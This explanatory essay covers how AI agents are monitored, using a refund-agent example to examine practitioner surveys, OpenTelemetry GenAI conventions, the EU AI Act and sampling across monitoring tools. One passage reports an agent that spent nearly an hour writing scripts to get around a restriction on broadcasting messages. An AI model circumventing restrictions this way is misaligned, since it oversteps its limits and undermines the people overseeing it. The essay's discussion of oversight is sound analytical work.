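Pan and colleagues summarise the first figure by writing that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the survey question doesn't support "primarily". Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system's outputs, and 23 of the 31 ticked at least one human method, such as expert review or deliberate attempts to make the system fail. The question didn't cover which method they relied on most, or whether they checked live outputs or only test runs. The interviews are better evidence for the stronger claim, because in several of those teams an expert approves what the agent proposes before anyone acts on it. With 31 respondents, even a random sample would only place the true share between about 57% and 86%.

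The 52% figure may also overstate the use of LLM judges. It counts the 16 respondents who selected any model-based method, including asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. About 12 of the 16 also used human checks, so roughly four used models without human checks.

All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge paired it with human review. The judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample lets the team estimate how many errors the judge misses. Suppose the shop's judge gives high scores to 900 of 1,000 refund decisions, and employees review the other 100 plus 45 drawn at random from the 900. If two of those 45 break the policy, then roughly 40 of the 900 probably do, with a wide margin of error. The $129 refund might well be among them if the judge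 made the same mistake about the policy as the agent.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Regulated fields have little public data, so experts have to write and label the cases, which took months in the insurance and outage projects. Another team found that each client had its own tools and local ways of speaking, so a test set for one client didn't suit the next. Teams without benchmarks relied on user feedback, monitoring in production and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent. Of the five teams with a benchmark, one built it from scratch with expert labels, and the others adapted material such as logs and support tickets. Without a benchmark, monitoring after release has to find errors that a test might have caught earlier.

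Feedback from live use often comes too late to do that well. A coding agent gets some feedback almost at once, because its program either compiles and passes the tests or doesn't. The team with the insurance agent learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. If the shop discovered in a quarterly audit that its agent had misread the policy, the agent could have been paying out wrongly for three months.

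Pan and colleagues name reliability as the top challenge in developing agents, but the survey only weakly supports this. Eleven of 29 respondents gave first place to a category that combined reliability with scale, speed and limited computing resources. Respondents were also ranking categories by importance for further development, not by difficulty. Bias and fairness came under "transparency and governance", which only one of the 29 put first. Most of the others were evidently not working on bias, though they may still have considered it.

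### Standards or limits

The NIST participants mostly describe what is missing. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed work around the same gaps by limiting what their agents may do, so that people can check them. Sixteen of the 20 gave their agent a predefined workflow. Six gave it read-only access to data, and three confined it to a sandbox, a copy of the system in which mistakes do no harm. One agent that investigates outages writes a report and leaves the repair to engineers. The equivalent for the shop would be an agent that drafts each refund decision and an employee who releases the money. The employee would have only a short run to read.

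The two accounts are compatible, and they differ partly because different people were answering different questions. More than half of those at NIST's largest workshop (about 84 of 157) described themselves as academic researchers, and the organisers asked about gaps and barriers, so the lack of a standard was a natural answer. Pan and colleagues asked engineers how their systems worked. Engineers with deadlines can't wait for a standard, but they can limit what an agent is able to do, for example by removing its permission to change the database.

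Such limits suit some agents better than others. Of the 67 deployed agents in the survey, 52% served the organisation's own employees, who can often spot a mistake before it reaches a customer. Most could also take minutes to respond, which leaves time for someone to check the output. The refund agent serves customers who expect an immediate reply, and 40% of the surveyed agents also mainly served outside customers.

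Neither study has a representative sample. NIST restricted its two smaller workshops to invited specialists and included no papers released after June 2025. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and through events and courses on agents, several of them linked to Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They also chose systems that had reached users, which excluded teams that abandoned an agent because nobody could check its outputs. The study therefore probably makes human checking look more workable than it is. Both studies rely on what people said about their systems, without independent inspection. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

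### When a bad score changes nothing

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, though many of these products are not agents (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had difficulty turning the results of their checks into improvements.

One cause is technical. If the shop finds that 8% of refund replies make claims the policy doesn't support, the fault could lie in the instructions to the model, the policy lookup, the model itself or some combination. The team has to design further tests to find out which, and one participant said it was sometimes easier to rebuild the whole product.

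The other causes are organisational. One participant asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how well the supplied documents support its answers. The best reply was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product if the score were bad enough. The team had chosen groundedness because people objected to it least. Another participant said that teams that hear of problems late in development tend to release the product anyway and never fix them.

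Ten of the 19 said they had to campaign within their company for time and money to evaluate the product at all. Monitoring can therefore stay weak even at a company that has bought good tools. A more accurate score is unlikely to change much if nobody has decided in advance which score will stop the refunds and who has the authority to stop them.

Developers can depend on another team even to see evaluation results. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who were adding language models to its products. One said that another team owned the evaluation infrastructure and that the dashboard sometimes had no data for the previous two weeks, so someone had to find its owners. Splunk's respondents may have meant something similar when they said that another team was responsible for monitoring. In the survey accompanying the interviews,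 30% agreed that measurements from live use gave only weak signals about the quality of outputs. Fewer than 3% of the people invited to the survey responded, and only 182 of them answered the part on language models.

### Whether people can keep checking

Pan and colleagues think human involvement could remain a deliberate part of how agents work rather than just a stopgap. That depends on how many outputs people must check and how long each check takes. One participant told van der Maden and colleagues that "humans don't scale." If a shop employee takes two minutes to check each refund request, 200 requests a day take just under seven hours, or about one person's workday. At 5,000 requests a day, the shop would need about 21 people and lose much of the saving from the agent. Each check also takes longer when the agent's runs are longer.

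More recent interviews suggest that some teams have already reached this point. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents at 12 organisations between February and May 2026. One said that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another described a backlog of changes awaiting review.

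These accounts are especially discouraging because they concern coding, where Pan and colleagues found fast automatic checks. Even so, 18 of the 20 builders had no signal they trusted to tell them whether an agent's output was good. Tests can show that a program works without showing that it is secure or easy to maintain. The interviewees may not be typical, since 15 of them worked at large technology companies, but those companies probably have more resources for checking than most.

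A team also has to keep checking an agent after a careful first review. Lyu and colleagues found that an update by the model's provider can change an agent's behaviour even when the team has altered nothing. If the shop's staff reviewed 500 refunds in May and found them sound, an update in June would make those reviews much weaker evidence about refunds in July.

Some developers have responded by handing diagnosis and repair back to AI and relying on tests to confirm the result. In a follow-up survey of 80 practitioners, 54% rated this as effective, the lowest rating of the 12 practices covered, while 81% rated enforcing high-risk limits in software, instead of in instructions to the model, as effective. The difference matters because agents can work around restrictions. One interviewee described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction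 on broadcasting messages. A shop, for example, would be safer with a payment service that rejects late card refunds than with an instruction telling the agent not to make them.

People at the leading AI companies already read only a tiny part of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's reports that the company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Close investigation is possible but expensive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reviewed one incident. They had to cover about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The work took six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000.

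*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should supervise agents while they run, because reviewing finished outputs misses errors. This makes sense when an agent is making a large payment, but it takes even more of people's time than reviewing outputs, so few organisations could do it for every run.

People will probably keep checking every output only where volumes are low or mistakes are very damaging. Random samples are much easier to sustain because the precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on sample size and hardly at all on the total number of outputs. If the shop's staff review 300 randomly chosen refunds a month, they learn almost as much about the error rate of an agent that handles 100,000 requests as about one that handles 10,000. They would still miss nearly all individual mistakes, so the shop would also need firm limits on how much the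 agent can refund without approval.

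## What standards and laws specify, and what they leave open

The experts at NIST's workshops complained that they had no standards to monitor against, though several documents cover monitoring AI systems. OpenTelemetry publishes common names for the data that agents emit. The EU AI Act, an international management standard and a US government memorandum require keeping logs or monitoring systems in use. These documents would help the shop record what its refund agent did, but none limits how often the agent may be wrong.

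### Names for the steps of a run

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI give each kind of step an agreed name, which is recorded in the field `gen_ai.operation.name`. OpenTelemetry's list of fields, *Gen AI*, includes the values `chat` for calling a chat model, `execute_tool` for using a tool, `retrieval` for searching stored documents, `invoke_agent` for running an agent and `invoke_workflow` for a larger process that may involve several agents. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a guide from the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, also lists operations for planning and agent memory.

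OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns a requirement level to each field that describes a model call. Programs must record "required" fields, should normally record "recommended" ones, and record "opt-in" fields only if the user asks for them. Only the operation and the provider are required in every case. The model's name is required if it is available, and token counts are recommended. A span can therefore comply while recording little more than a `chat` call to `openai`.

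A span for a whole agent run can also hold the agent's name, its version and an identifier for the conversation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* assigns the kind `CLIENT` to spans for agents that run as a remote service, and allows the kind `INTERNAL` for agents that run inside the calling program. A remote agent's span includes the time for the network trip to the service, which an internal agent doesn't need, though an internal agent may still wait for the remote models and tools it calls.

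Here is the trace of the $129 refund in these fields, with invented values. The table omits the prefix `gen_ai.` from the field names.

| Step | Span name | Kind | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | `invoke_agent refund_agent` | `INTERNAL` | `agent.version`: 1.4.0; `conversation.id`: conv_5512; `usage.input_tokens`: 1950; `usage.output_tokens`: 165 |
| Plan the work | `chat model-a` | `CLIENT` | `provider.name`: openai; `usage.input_tokens`: 640; `usage.output_tokens`: 45 |
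| Policy lookup | `execute_tool look_up_policy` | `INTERNAL` | `tool.name`: look_up_policy |
| Decide and write the reply | `chat model-a` | `CLIENT` | `provider.name`: openai; `response.id`: resp_81; `usage.input_tokens`: 1310; `usage.output_tokens`: 120 |
| Payment | `execute_tool issue_refund` | `INTERNAL` | `tool.name`: issue_refund; `tool.call.arguments` (opt-in): $129, card |

An engineer could now use any tool that follows the conventions to search for every run that called `issue_refund`, and could write a rule that the policy lookup must come before the payment. But no standard field holds the number of days since delivery or the limit for card refunds. If the shop adds its own field, such as `shop.days_since_delivery`, outside tools won't be able to interpret it.

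The conventions also let the shop record the policy lookup as `retrieval` instead of `execute_tool` if the lookup searches a collection of documents. The span could then list the documents found, each with at least an identifier and a relevance score. Neither the identifier nor the score shows that a policy is out of date, unless the shop gives every new version a new identifier.

A busy shop may keep only some of its traces. To help decide which to keep, the conventions list the fields a program should supply at the start of a model call: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. None of these depends on what the agent does next, so a system that decides at the start of the call cannot give priority to traces of suspicious refunds.

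### Message text stays out by default

The customer's message, the policy text and the agent's reply belong in `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages`. Both fields are opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that they are likely to contain personal data. The developer's guide *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives two more reasons to leave them off. Long prompts can exceed the size limits of many monitoring services, and the company that stores the traces probably restricts access to them less tightly than the shop restricts its own database.

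These are good reasons for the default, but without the text, neither an employee nor an LLM judge could find the refund mistake in the trace. The opt-in fields that raise privacy concerns also help reviewers check whether the agent's output is correct.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* offers a partial solution by letting a program store inputs and outputs in a separate event, independently of the trace. The shop could then let its engineers see timings and errors while only a few reviewers read what customers wrote. Not every programming language supports such events yet. The conventions also let programs shorten messages before recording them, which saves space but could remove the policy sentence that a judge needs.

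Wang points out that OpenTelemetry defines the structure of this data but not how long to keep it, who may read it or what to delete from it. The organization has to decide these itself, ideally before turning capture on.

### Following a call into another system

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. If the payment company offers refunds through an MCP server, the agent's request leaves the shop's program, and an ordinary trace may stop there.

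In an example from the Model Context Protocol, the agent passes the trace on to the server by adding a value called `traceparent` to the `_meta` part of its message. The value contains a 32-character trace identifier and a 16-character identifier for the span that made the call. The server reads both and attaches its own span to them. The vendor OpenObserve explains that the identifiers travel inside the message, not in HTTP headers, so the method also works without HTTP.

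If the shop and the payment company later disagree about what happened, both can look up the same identifier instead of matching records by time. Each company may still store its own spans in its own system, and the shared identifier doesn't give the shop access to the payment company's telemetry.

OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists the extra fields for such a call, including the protocol version, a session identifier and `mcp.method.name`, which would be `tools/call` for the refund. The tool's name still goes in `gen_ai.tool.name`. The vendor groundcover reports that MCP has deprecated its own logging format in favour of general observability tools. Messages in the old format had no natural link to a span, so teams needed special software to read them.

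### A place to write a score

OpenTelemetry's conventions also define an event for evaluation results, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`. The only field they always require is the name of the measure. They require a numerical score and a label such as `pass` where these apply, and recommend an explanation. The event should be attached to the span being evaluated or, if that isn't possible, record the identifier of the model's response.

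It is tempting to think that a standard score must be a meaningful one. The refund agent offers a simple test. Suppose an LLM judge makes the same mistake as the agent and records this result for the $129 refund:

- `gen_ai.evaluation.name`: PolicyCompliance
- `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value`: 1
- `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label`: pass
- `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation`: "The refund is within the 60-day limit."

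The event is valid even though its verdict is wrong. A program that chose `pass` or `fail` for each refund by coin toss would produce equally valid events, so the format carries no information about whether a score is right. Wang writes that evaluation is "represented—but not performed—by OpenTelemetry".

OpenTelemetry does not define what a score means. It notes that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" from one evaluator and "not relevant" from another, which is why the event has a label. In the version published before the conventions moved to a new repository, the event has no field for the judge's identity, its instructions or the threshold for passing. If the shop switches to a more lenient judge, its pass rate will rise, and the standard fields will not show why.

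Still, the format makes it easier to check whether scores are valid. Suppose employees review a random sample of 300 refunds and record their verdicts as evaluation events named `HumanReview`. Because both sets of events use the same response identifiers, the shop can compare them with a single query. If the employees find 15 wrong refunds and the judge passed six of them, the judge's recall in the sample is nine out of 15, or 60%. This is the shop's first estimate of the judge's recall, and it is rough because the sample contains so few wrong refunds.

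The event can also record an error type when the evaluation itself fails. If a judge times out on 50 refunds, the shop should count those refunds as unchecked. A dashboard that counts only the refunds a judge marked as wrong would make these 50 look fine.

### A vocabulary that keeps changing

OpenTelemetry has changed these conventions in every recent version. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists the changes up to version 1.41, and Wang describes the move in version 1.42.

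| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system`; new format for chat history |
| 1.38 | Evaluation event; more detail on tool calls |
| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | Span for retrieval; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Workflows; counts of reasoning tokens; separate spans for remote and internal agents |
| 1.42 | Move to a separate repository |

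Small changes to field names or values can break a dashboard. A chart that selects calls where `gen_ai.system` is `openai` will be empty once the shop's programs send only `gen_ai.provider.name`. Renaming the field in the chart isn't always enough, because some values also changed. OpenTelemetry lists the company xAI as `xai` under the old field and `x_ai` under the new one.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that existing instrumentation that follows version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions should not change what it emits by default. Its makers should instead let users switch to the new names with an environment variable, `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. Setting it to `gen_ai_latest_experimental` makes the instrumentation emit the newest names it supports and stop emitting the old ones.

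This protects existing dashboards, but two teams at the shop could run the same library and emit different fields because only one changed the setting. A team that opts in to "latest" may also get another set of names when it next updates the library.

In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI and MCP into their own repository so that they could develop at their own pace. The old page now holds only a notice, *Moved*, that the project no longer maintains that page. Wang stresses that the old definitions count as deprecated because they moved, not because the project has abandoned them. The new repository still had no official release on 21 August. On 4 December 2026, Holloran found that everything in it still had the status "Development", which means names can change. Holloran therefore advises teams to pin their instrumentation versions and avoid dashboards whose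 fields they can't rename.

The names have probably changed since the move. The older list calls the count of tokens written to a provider's cache `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, while Holloran's guide calls it `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`. Greptime dates the cached-token fields to version 1.40, so this field seems to have had two names within a fairly short time.

### One fact, several names

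Two other sets of conventions are in wide use. Arize AI, a monitoring vendor, maintains OpenInference, and the company Traceloop created OpenLLMetry. Both build on OpenTelemetry, so their spans travel through the same pipelines as other OpenTelemetry spans, but their fields can differ. OpenInference uses its own field names, such as `openinference.span.kind` for the type of step. OpenLLMetry is closer to the official conventions, to which Traceloop contributed, but adds fields that begin with `traceloop`.

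Many projects have also made up names of their own. Drupal's *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a proposal for a module of the website software Drupal, describes one that used plain names such as `provider` and `model`. The deciding call in the refund read 1,310 tokens, and a monitoring tool might have to look for that number in any of these places:

| Conventions | Where the 1,310 input tokens are |
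|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry, current | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` |
| OpenTelemetry, deprecated | `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` |
| OpenInference | `llm.token_count.prompt` |
| OpenLLMetry, earlier releases | `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` |
| Drupal module | Inside `token_usage`, with other counts |

The attribute that stores a tool's name also varies. The evaluation library TruLens stores the name of an MCP tool in `ai.observability.mcp.tool_name`, according to its *MCP Instrumentation* documentation, while OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.tool.name`.

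One common remedy is to record the same fact twice. The Drupal proposal is to emit the official fields alongside the old ones and remove the old ones later. TruLens' *Semantic Conventions* describes a similar approach, in which the library emits its own fields and adds official ones where they exist. This lets more tools read the data but makes the spans larger.

The conventions also differ in what they capture by default. OpenInference and OpenLLMetry record prompts and replies unless the user turns this off, while OpenTelemetry records them only if the user turns this on. A team that switches from OpenLLMetry to OpenTelemetry's defaults may gain standard names but lose the text its LLM judge was evaluating.

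A shared name with different meanings is probably a worse problem than different names. Holloran gives the example of `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, which should include tokens that the provider reads from a cache. OpenAI's count includes them, but Anthropic reports them separately from its `input_tokens`. If 1,000 of the refund's 1,310 tokens came from a cache, a program that copied Anthropic's figure into `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` would record 310, which is about three-quarters too low.

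A wrong name usually leaves a chart empty, which leads someone to investigate, but a chart with the wrong meaning looks normal. Wrong timings can also look normal. The span for a model call should cover automatic retries, but if a developer starts a new span for each attempt, a request that failed and then succeeded can look like one fast call.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main logging and monitoring duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk. The Act does require that customers can tell they are dealing with an AI system, but that duty does not cover whether refunds are correct.

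But if the shop also runs an agent that decides which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that agent would probably be high-risk. If the shop built the agent and uses it under its own name, it is both the "provider", which is responsible for the system's design, and the "deployer", which uses it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article does not specify field names or, for most systems, which events to record. The provider of the credit agent has to decide whether it is enough to log that the model ran, or whether the log must also contain the customer's data and the reason for the decision. A trace with OpenTelemetry's default settings would contain neither, so assuming that such a trace satisfies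 the Act would be risky.

Article 12 is much more exact about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This suggests that a law can specify useful data when lawmakers have a particular use in mind.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. If the shop's monitoring service deletes traces after 30 days, the shop would have to store copies elsewhere. The phrase "under their control" leaves a gap, because the company that supplies the model may hold part of the record. The articles also don't mention sampling, so if the shop keeps one trace in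 ten to save money, it is unclear whether the other nine count as logs it had to keep.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use, so the quality of the monitoring depends heavily on those instructions. For the credit agent, the shop would be monitoring its own system against instructions it had written. Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

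Under Article 72, providers must have a plan for monitoring systems after release. They must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and the measures used in the instructions. The Act therefore requires providers to publish a figure but does not set what it must be. A declared figure, such as 95% accuracy, still gives deployers and regulators a claim to test.

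None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, but the 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

### Management standards and the US memorandum

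ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows it. The organisation must decide what to monitor, how and when to measure it, and when to analyse the results, and it must keep evidence that it did so. Under one of the standard's controls, the organisation should enable event logging at least while a system is in use.

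A certificate is therefore evidence that the shop follows an orderly process, but it doesn't establish that the agent's outputs are correct. The shop could measure response time and complaints, review them every month, keep careful minutes and pass its audit while the agent went on misreading the refund policy. A good auditor might ask why nobody measured compliance with the policy, but the standard doesn't require that measure.

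ISO and IEC have also worked on a narrower standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which became a draft international standard in 2025. It sets out common requirements for logging events and a model of the information to record. It could specify some of what Article 12 leaves open, and European standards bodies have planned to adopt it for that purpose. But a common information model would not establish which decisions are wrong.

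In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to federal agencies' own use of AI, so it doesn't bind the shop. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use and then monitor it, with periodic human review where feasible. Monitoring should detect changes in the system, its data and the setting where the agency uses it. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact AI that falls short, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

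The memorandum's emphasis on human review and on changes after release matches what practitioners told both Pan and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues about their own work. But the memorandum does not specify a sample size or an error rate. One agency could comply by reviewing 20 decisions a year and another by reviewing 2,000 a month, but only the second would be likely to notice a fault that affects one decision in 100.

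### Whether to finish the standards now

OpenTelemetry's history gives the best argument for waiting to declare its conventions stable. Greptime explains that an earlier version recorded every message in a conversation as a separate event. Long conversations then produced many small events that were hard to search, and the project replaced the design. If OpenTelemetry had declared the conventions stable at that point, it would have had to keep a bad design or break its promise of stability. The conventions would also have lacked fields for MCP, workflows and reasoning tokens, which came later.

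But companies keep building in the meantime. They invent names, as the Drupal developers did, and then have to support them for years. Each change to the official names also creates work for everyone who has adopted them. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) acknowledges that it takes substantial engineering time to fit the conventions to each new framework and maintain the result as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with software that checks the telemetry and engineers who review the plan and the code.

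If that works well, changes will take less work and there will be more reason to wait. Although automatic checks can confirm that a program sends an input-token count under the right name, they would not catch a count that wrongly leaves out cached tokens.

OpenTelemetry marks the status of each field separately. On the model-call span, the error type and the server's address and port are already "stable", while dozens of other fields are still in development. The project could also stabilize a small core, such as the operation, provider, requested model, tool name and response identifier, and leave the newer parts open to change. That seems better than waiting for everything to settle. The new repository had 123 open issues by 22 May 2026, so a complete and final set of conventions is unlikely to arrive soon.

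Delay is harder to defend for legal duties, because a company can't recover logs it never kept. The shop could start keeping six months of records for its credit agent today, using whatever field names it likes, and convert the names when the standards are ready.

### What each document fixes

There is a reasonable case for leaving the acceptable error rate out of a general standard, since a rate that is tolerable for refunds could be disastrous for a hospital's notes. The case for leaving out the quality measure is weaker, because a rule for one type of use can name a measure, as New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools does. A general standard could also require each organisation to choose its own limit before release and to report how often a random sample exceeds it, but none of these four documents does so.

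| Document | Field names | Content to keep | Retention | Quality measure | Acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Yes, but they may change | Message text is opt-in | Not set | Evaluator chooses | Not set |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not set | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; a specific list for remote biometric identification | At least six months | Provider chooses and declares | "Appropriate" accuracy, with no figure |
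| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not set | Event logs, at least during use; organisation chooses the events | Organisation chooses | Organisation chooses | Not set |
| M-25-21, high-impact AI | Not set | Not set | Not set | Agency chooses | Not set |

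## What happens when AI tools are added to a divided monitoring stack

An organisation's monitoring stack consists of its monitoring tools, their data stores and the links between them. The average organisation in New Relic's surveys already ran four or five tools. The shop might use one for its servers and web requests, another for its logs and a third for errors on its website. If it buys a tool to trace and score the refund agent, it will learn more about the agent's answers, but it may still struggle to explain faults whose causes lie in parts of the system that only the older tools record.

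### The argument that layering is risky

The worry about adding AI tools on top of a divided stack rests on four premises:

1. Each tool records only part of the system.
2. The tools' records don't join.
3. Some faults begin in the part that one tool records and do their damage in the part that another records, so people miss the cause.
4. Each new tool adds to the bill and the number of alerts.

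If all four hold, the shop could pay more, get more alerts and still miss faults that better-connected tools would have exposed.

Each tool records only part of the system. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sorts the research into five layers: activity inside the model, the model's confidence, its behaviour, summaries for operations staff, and hardware timing. Partial records do little harm if people can combine them, so how much the division matters depends mostly on whether the records can be combined and how many faults span more than one of them.

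In the case of the $129 refund, the agent received the right policy and misread it, so one model call contains both the cause and the error. But suppose a server restarts and reloads last year's policy, which did allow card refunds for 60 days. The general tool would record a routine restart, and the AI tool would record that the agent correctly followed the policy it was given. An engineer would need both records, matched in time, to work out why the shop had started paying late refunds to cards.

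### How the records come apart

Langfuse sells a tool that traces and scores calls to language models, and its documentation describes problems that can arise when a company runs it beside general tools such as Datadog and Sentry. Many of these tools use OpenTelemetry, which gives each program one central hub for its spans, and each tool attaches its own processor to that hub. If Sentry sets up the hub first, Langfuse's processor may never attach, and its dashboard stays empty. Adding Langfuse can also reduce what Sentry records, because a developer who turns off Sentry's automatic setup to make room for Langfuse can break Sentry's tracing unless they replace all the parts of that setup by hand.

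Filters can also split a trace. Langfuse by default keeps only spans related to language models, so its users don't have to sort through thousands of database calls. But if the filter removes the span for the customer's web request, the model call inside it loses its parent and appears as a separate trace. The shop's AI team could then read the refund decision but not tell which web request led to it.

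Traces also tend to stop where one service calls another. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes traces of language model services that often stay inside the service, covering its queues, batches and hardware. If the refund agent waits 20 seconds for the model's reply, the shop's trace contains one slow call, and the explanation may be in a trace that only the model's provider has.

The hosting company can add another layer of monitoring. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, automatically inserts its own telemetry. Langfuse warns that tracing code that worked on a developer's machine may produce no traces on AgentCore.

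Tools can report different figures even when the records are complete. Langfuse lists unexpected field names as one reason token counts and costs go missing. Tokens can also be counted twice. In the refund trace, the two model calls read 640 and 1,310 tokens, and the span for the whole request repeats their sum, 1,950. A tool that adds up every span will report 3,900 tokens, while one that reads only the top span will report 1,950. If the shop uses both, it has two figures for the same refund, even though every span is accurate.

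A shared hub also sends every span to every attached tool unless someone sets a filter. If the shop records message text so that an LLM judge can read it, the customer's account of her late return may also end up in the general tool. If she asks the shop to delete her data, staff have to find each copy. Automatic redaction helps but can remove the identifiers that connect the tools. Langfuse gives the example of Pydantic Logfire, a monitoring tool that blanks out values containing words such as "session" and can erase the session identifiers that Langfuse needs.

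Alerts multiply in a similar way. If the policy lookup fails for an hour, the general tool alerts the operations team to failed calls, while the AI tool alerts the AI team to a rise in unsupported replies. Without a shared identifier, the two teams may spend the morning investigating the same fault separately. In TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability*, the consultant Varun Raj describes platform, security and governance teams that each handle part of AI monitoring, with nobody responsible for all of it.

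The extra cost depends partly on configuration. Langfuse charges for every span it receives, so a loose filter that lets through web requests and database calls can raise the bill considerably. The shop would be paying again to store spans that its general tool already had.

### Sampling 50 failed requests

Monitoring tools often keep only a sample of traces to save money. Suppose the refund agent fails on 50 requests in a week. The general tool keeps a random 10% of all requests, and the AI tool independently keeps a random 20%. The chance that both keep a given request is 2% (0.10 × 0.20). The shop can expect to follow about one of the 50 failures from end to end, and there is a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that it can't follow any.

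If both tools use the same random number to decide whether to keep a request, the 10% of requests that the general tool keeps are all among the 20% that the AI tool keeps. Both tools then have records of the same 10% of requests, including about five of the 50 failures, and the chance that they have no failures in common falls to 0.5%.

| Expected number of the 50 failures held by | Independent choices | Shared choice |
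|---|---|---|
| Both tools | 1 | 5 |
| The general tool only | 4 | 0 |
| The AI tool only | 9 | 5 |
| Neither tool | 36 | 40 |

With a shared choice, the general tool still holds five failures and the AI tool ten, but more failures appear in both, so four more failures leave no record. This is worthwhile if engineers need both halves of the record, as they would for the outdated policy. It doesn't help with the misread policy, because the AI tool's record is enough to find that error and the shop has ten such records either way.

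OpenTelemetry has designed a way for tools to coordinate which traces they keep without exchanging messages. The last 56 bits of a trace's identifier serve as a random number, R. Each tool sets a threshold, T, and keeps the trace if R is at least T. A tool that keeps 20% of traces sets T at 80% of the range, and one that keeps 10% sets it at 90%, so the first tool keeps every trace that the second keeps. In OpenTelemetry's example, a website's front end keeps every trace, a storage service keeps one in 10 and a cache keeps one in 1,000. With the shared number, one trace in 1,000 is complete, compared with one in 10,000 if each tool chose independently.

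The method works only if both tools receive the same identifier and apply the same rule. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, the specification for this method, warns of "traces that are unusable" if they don't. Google Cloud likewise tells customers who sample at random to expect incomplete traces.

Real tools can also interfere with each other in a way that the calculation leaves out. According to Langfuse, when it shares a hub with Sentry, Sentry's sampling rate applies to both. If the shop has set Sentry to keep 10% of traces, only 10% of the agent's model calls reach Langfuse. An LLM judge meant to score every refund would then score one in ten, and a manager who didn't know about the sampling would count about a tenth of the bad refunds.

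Langfuse's remedy, which it recommends for most AI applications, is a separate hub for its tool. Sentry's sampling then no longer matters, but the two tools' spans lose their connection. This is some of the best evidence that the records don't join in practice, because Langfuse has every reason to make its product fit in and still advises most customers to keep it separate.

A company could also wait until a request ends before deciding whether to keep its trace. It could then keep every trace that contains an error and a small sample of the rest. This would save the failed policy lookups, but the $129 refund finished with a 200 on every span, so its trace would be kept only if it fell into the small sample.

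### What different tools record

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares 16 approaches to recording what agents do. Some of these approaches overlap very little.

| Approach | What it records | What it could add for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrace | Inputs and results of the agent's functions, and any reasoning the agent states | The stated reason for applying the 60-day limit |
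| AgentSight | Model traffic and operating-system events | Files and programs the agent used |
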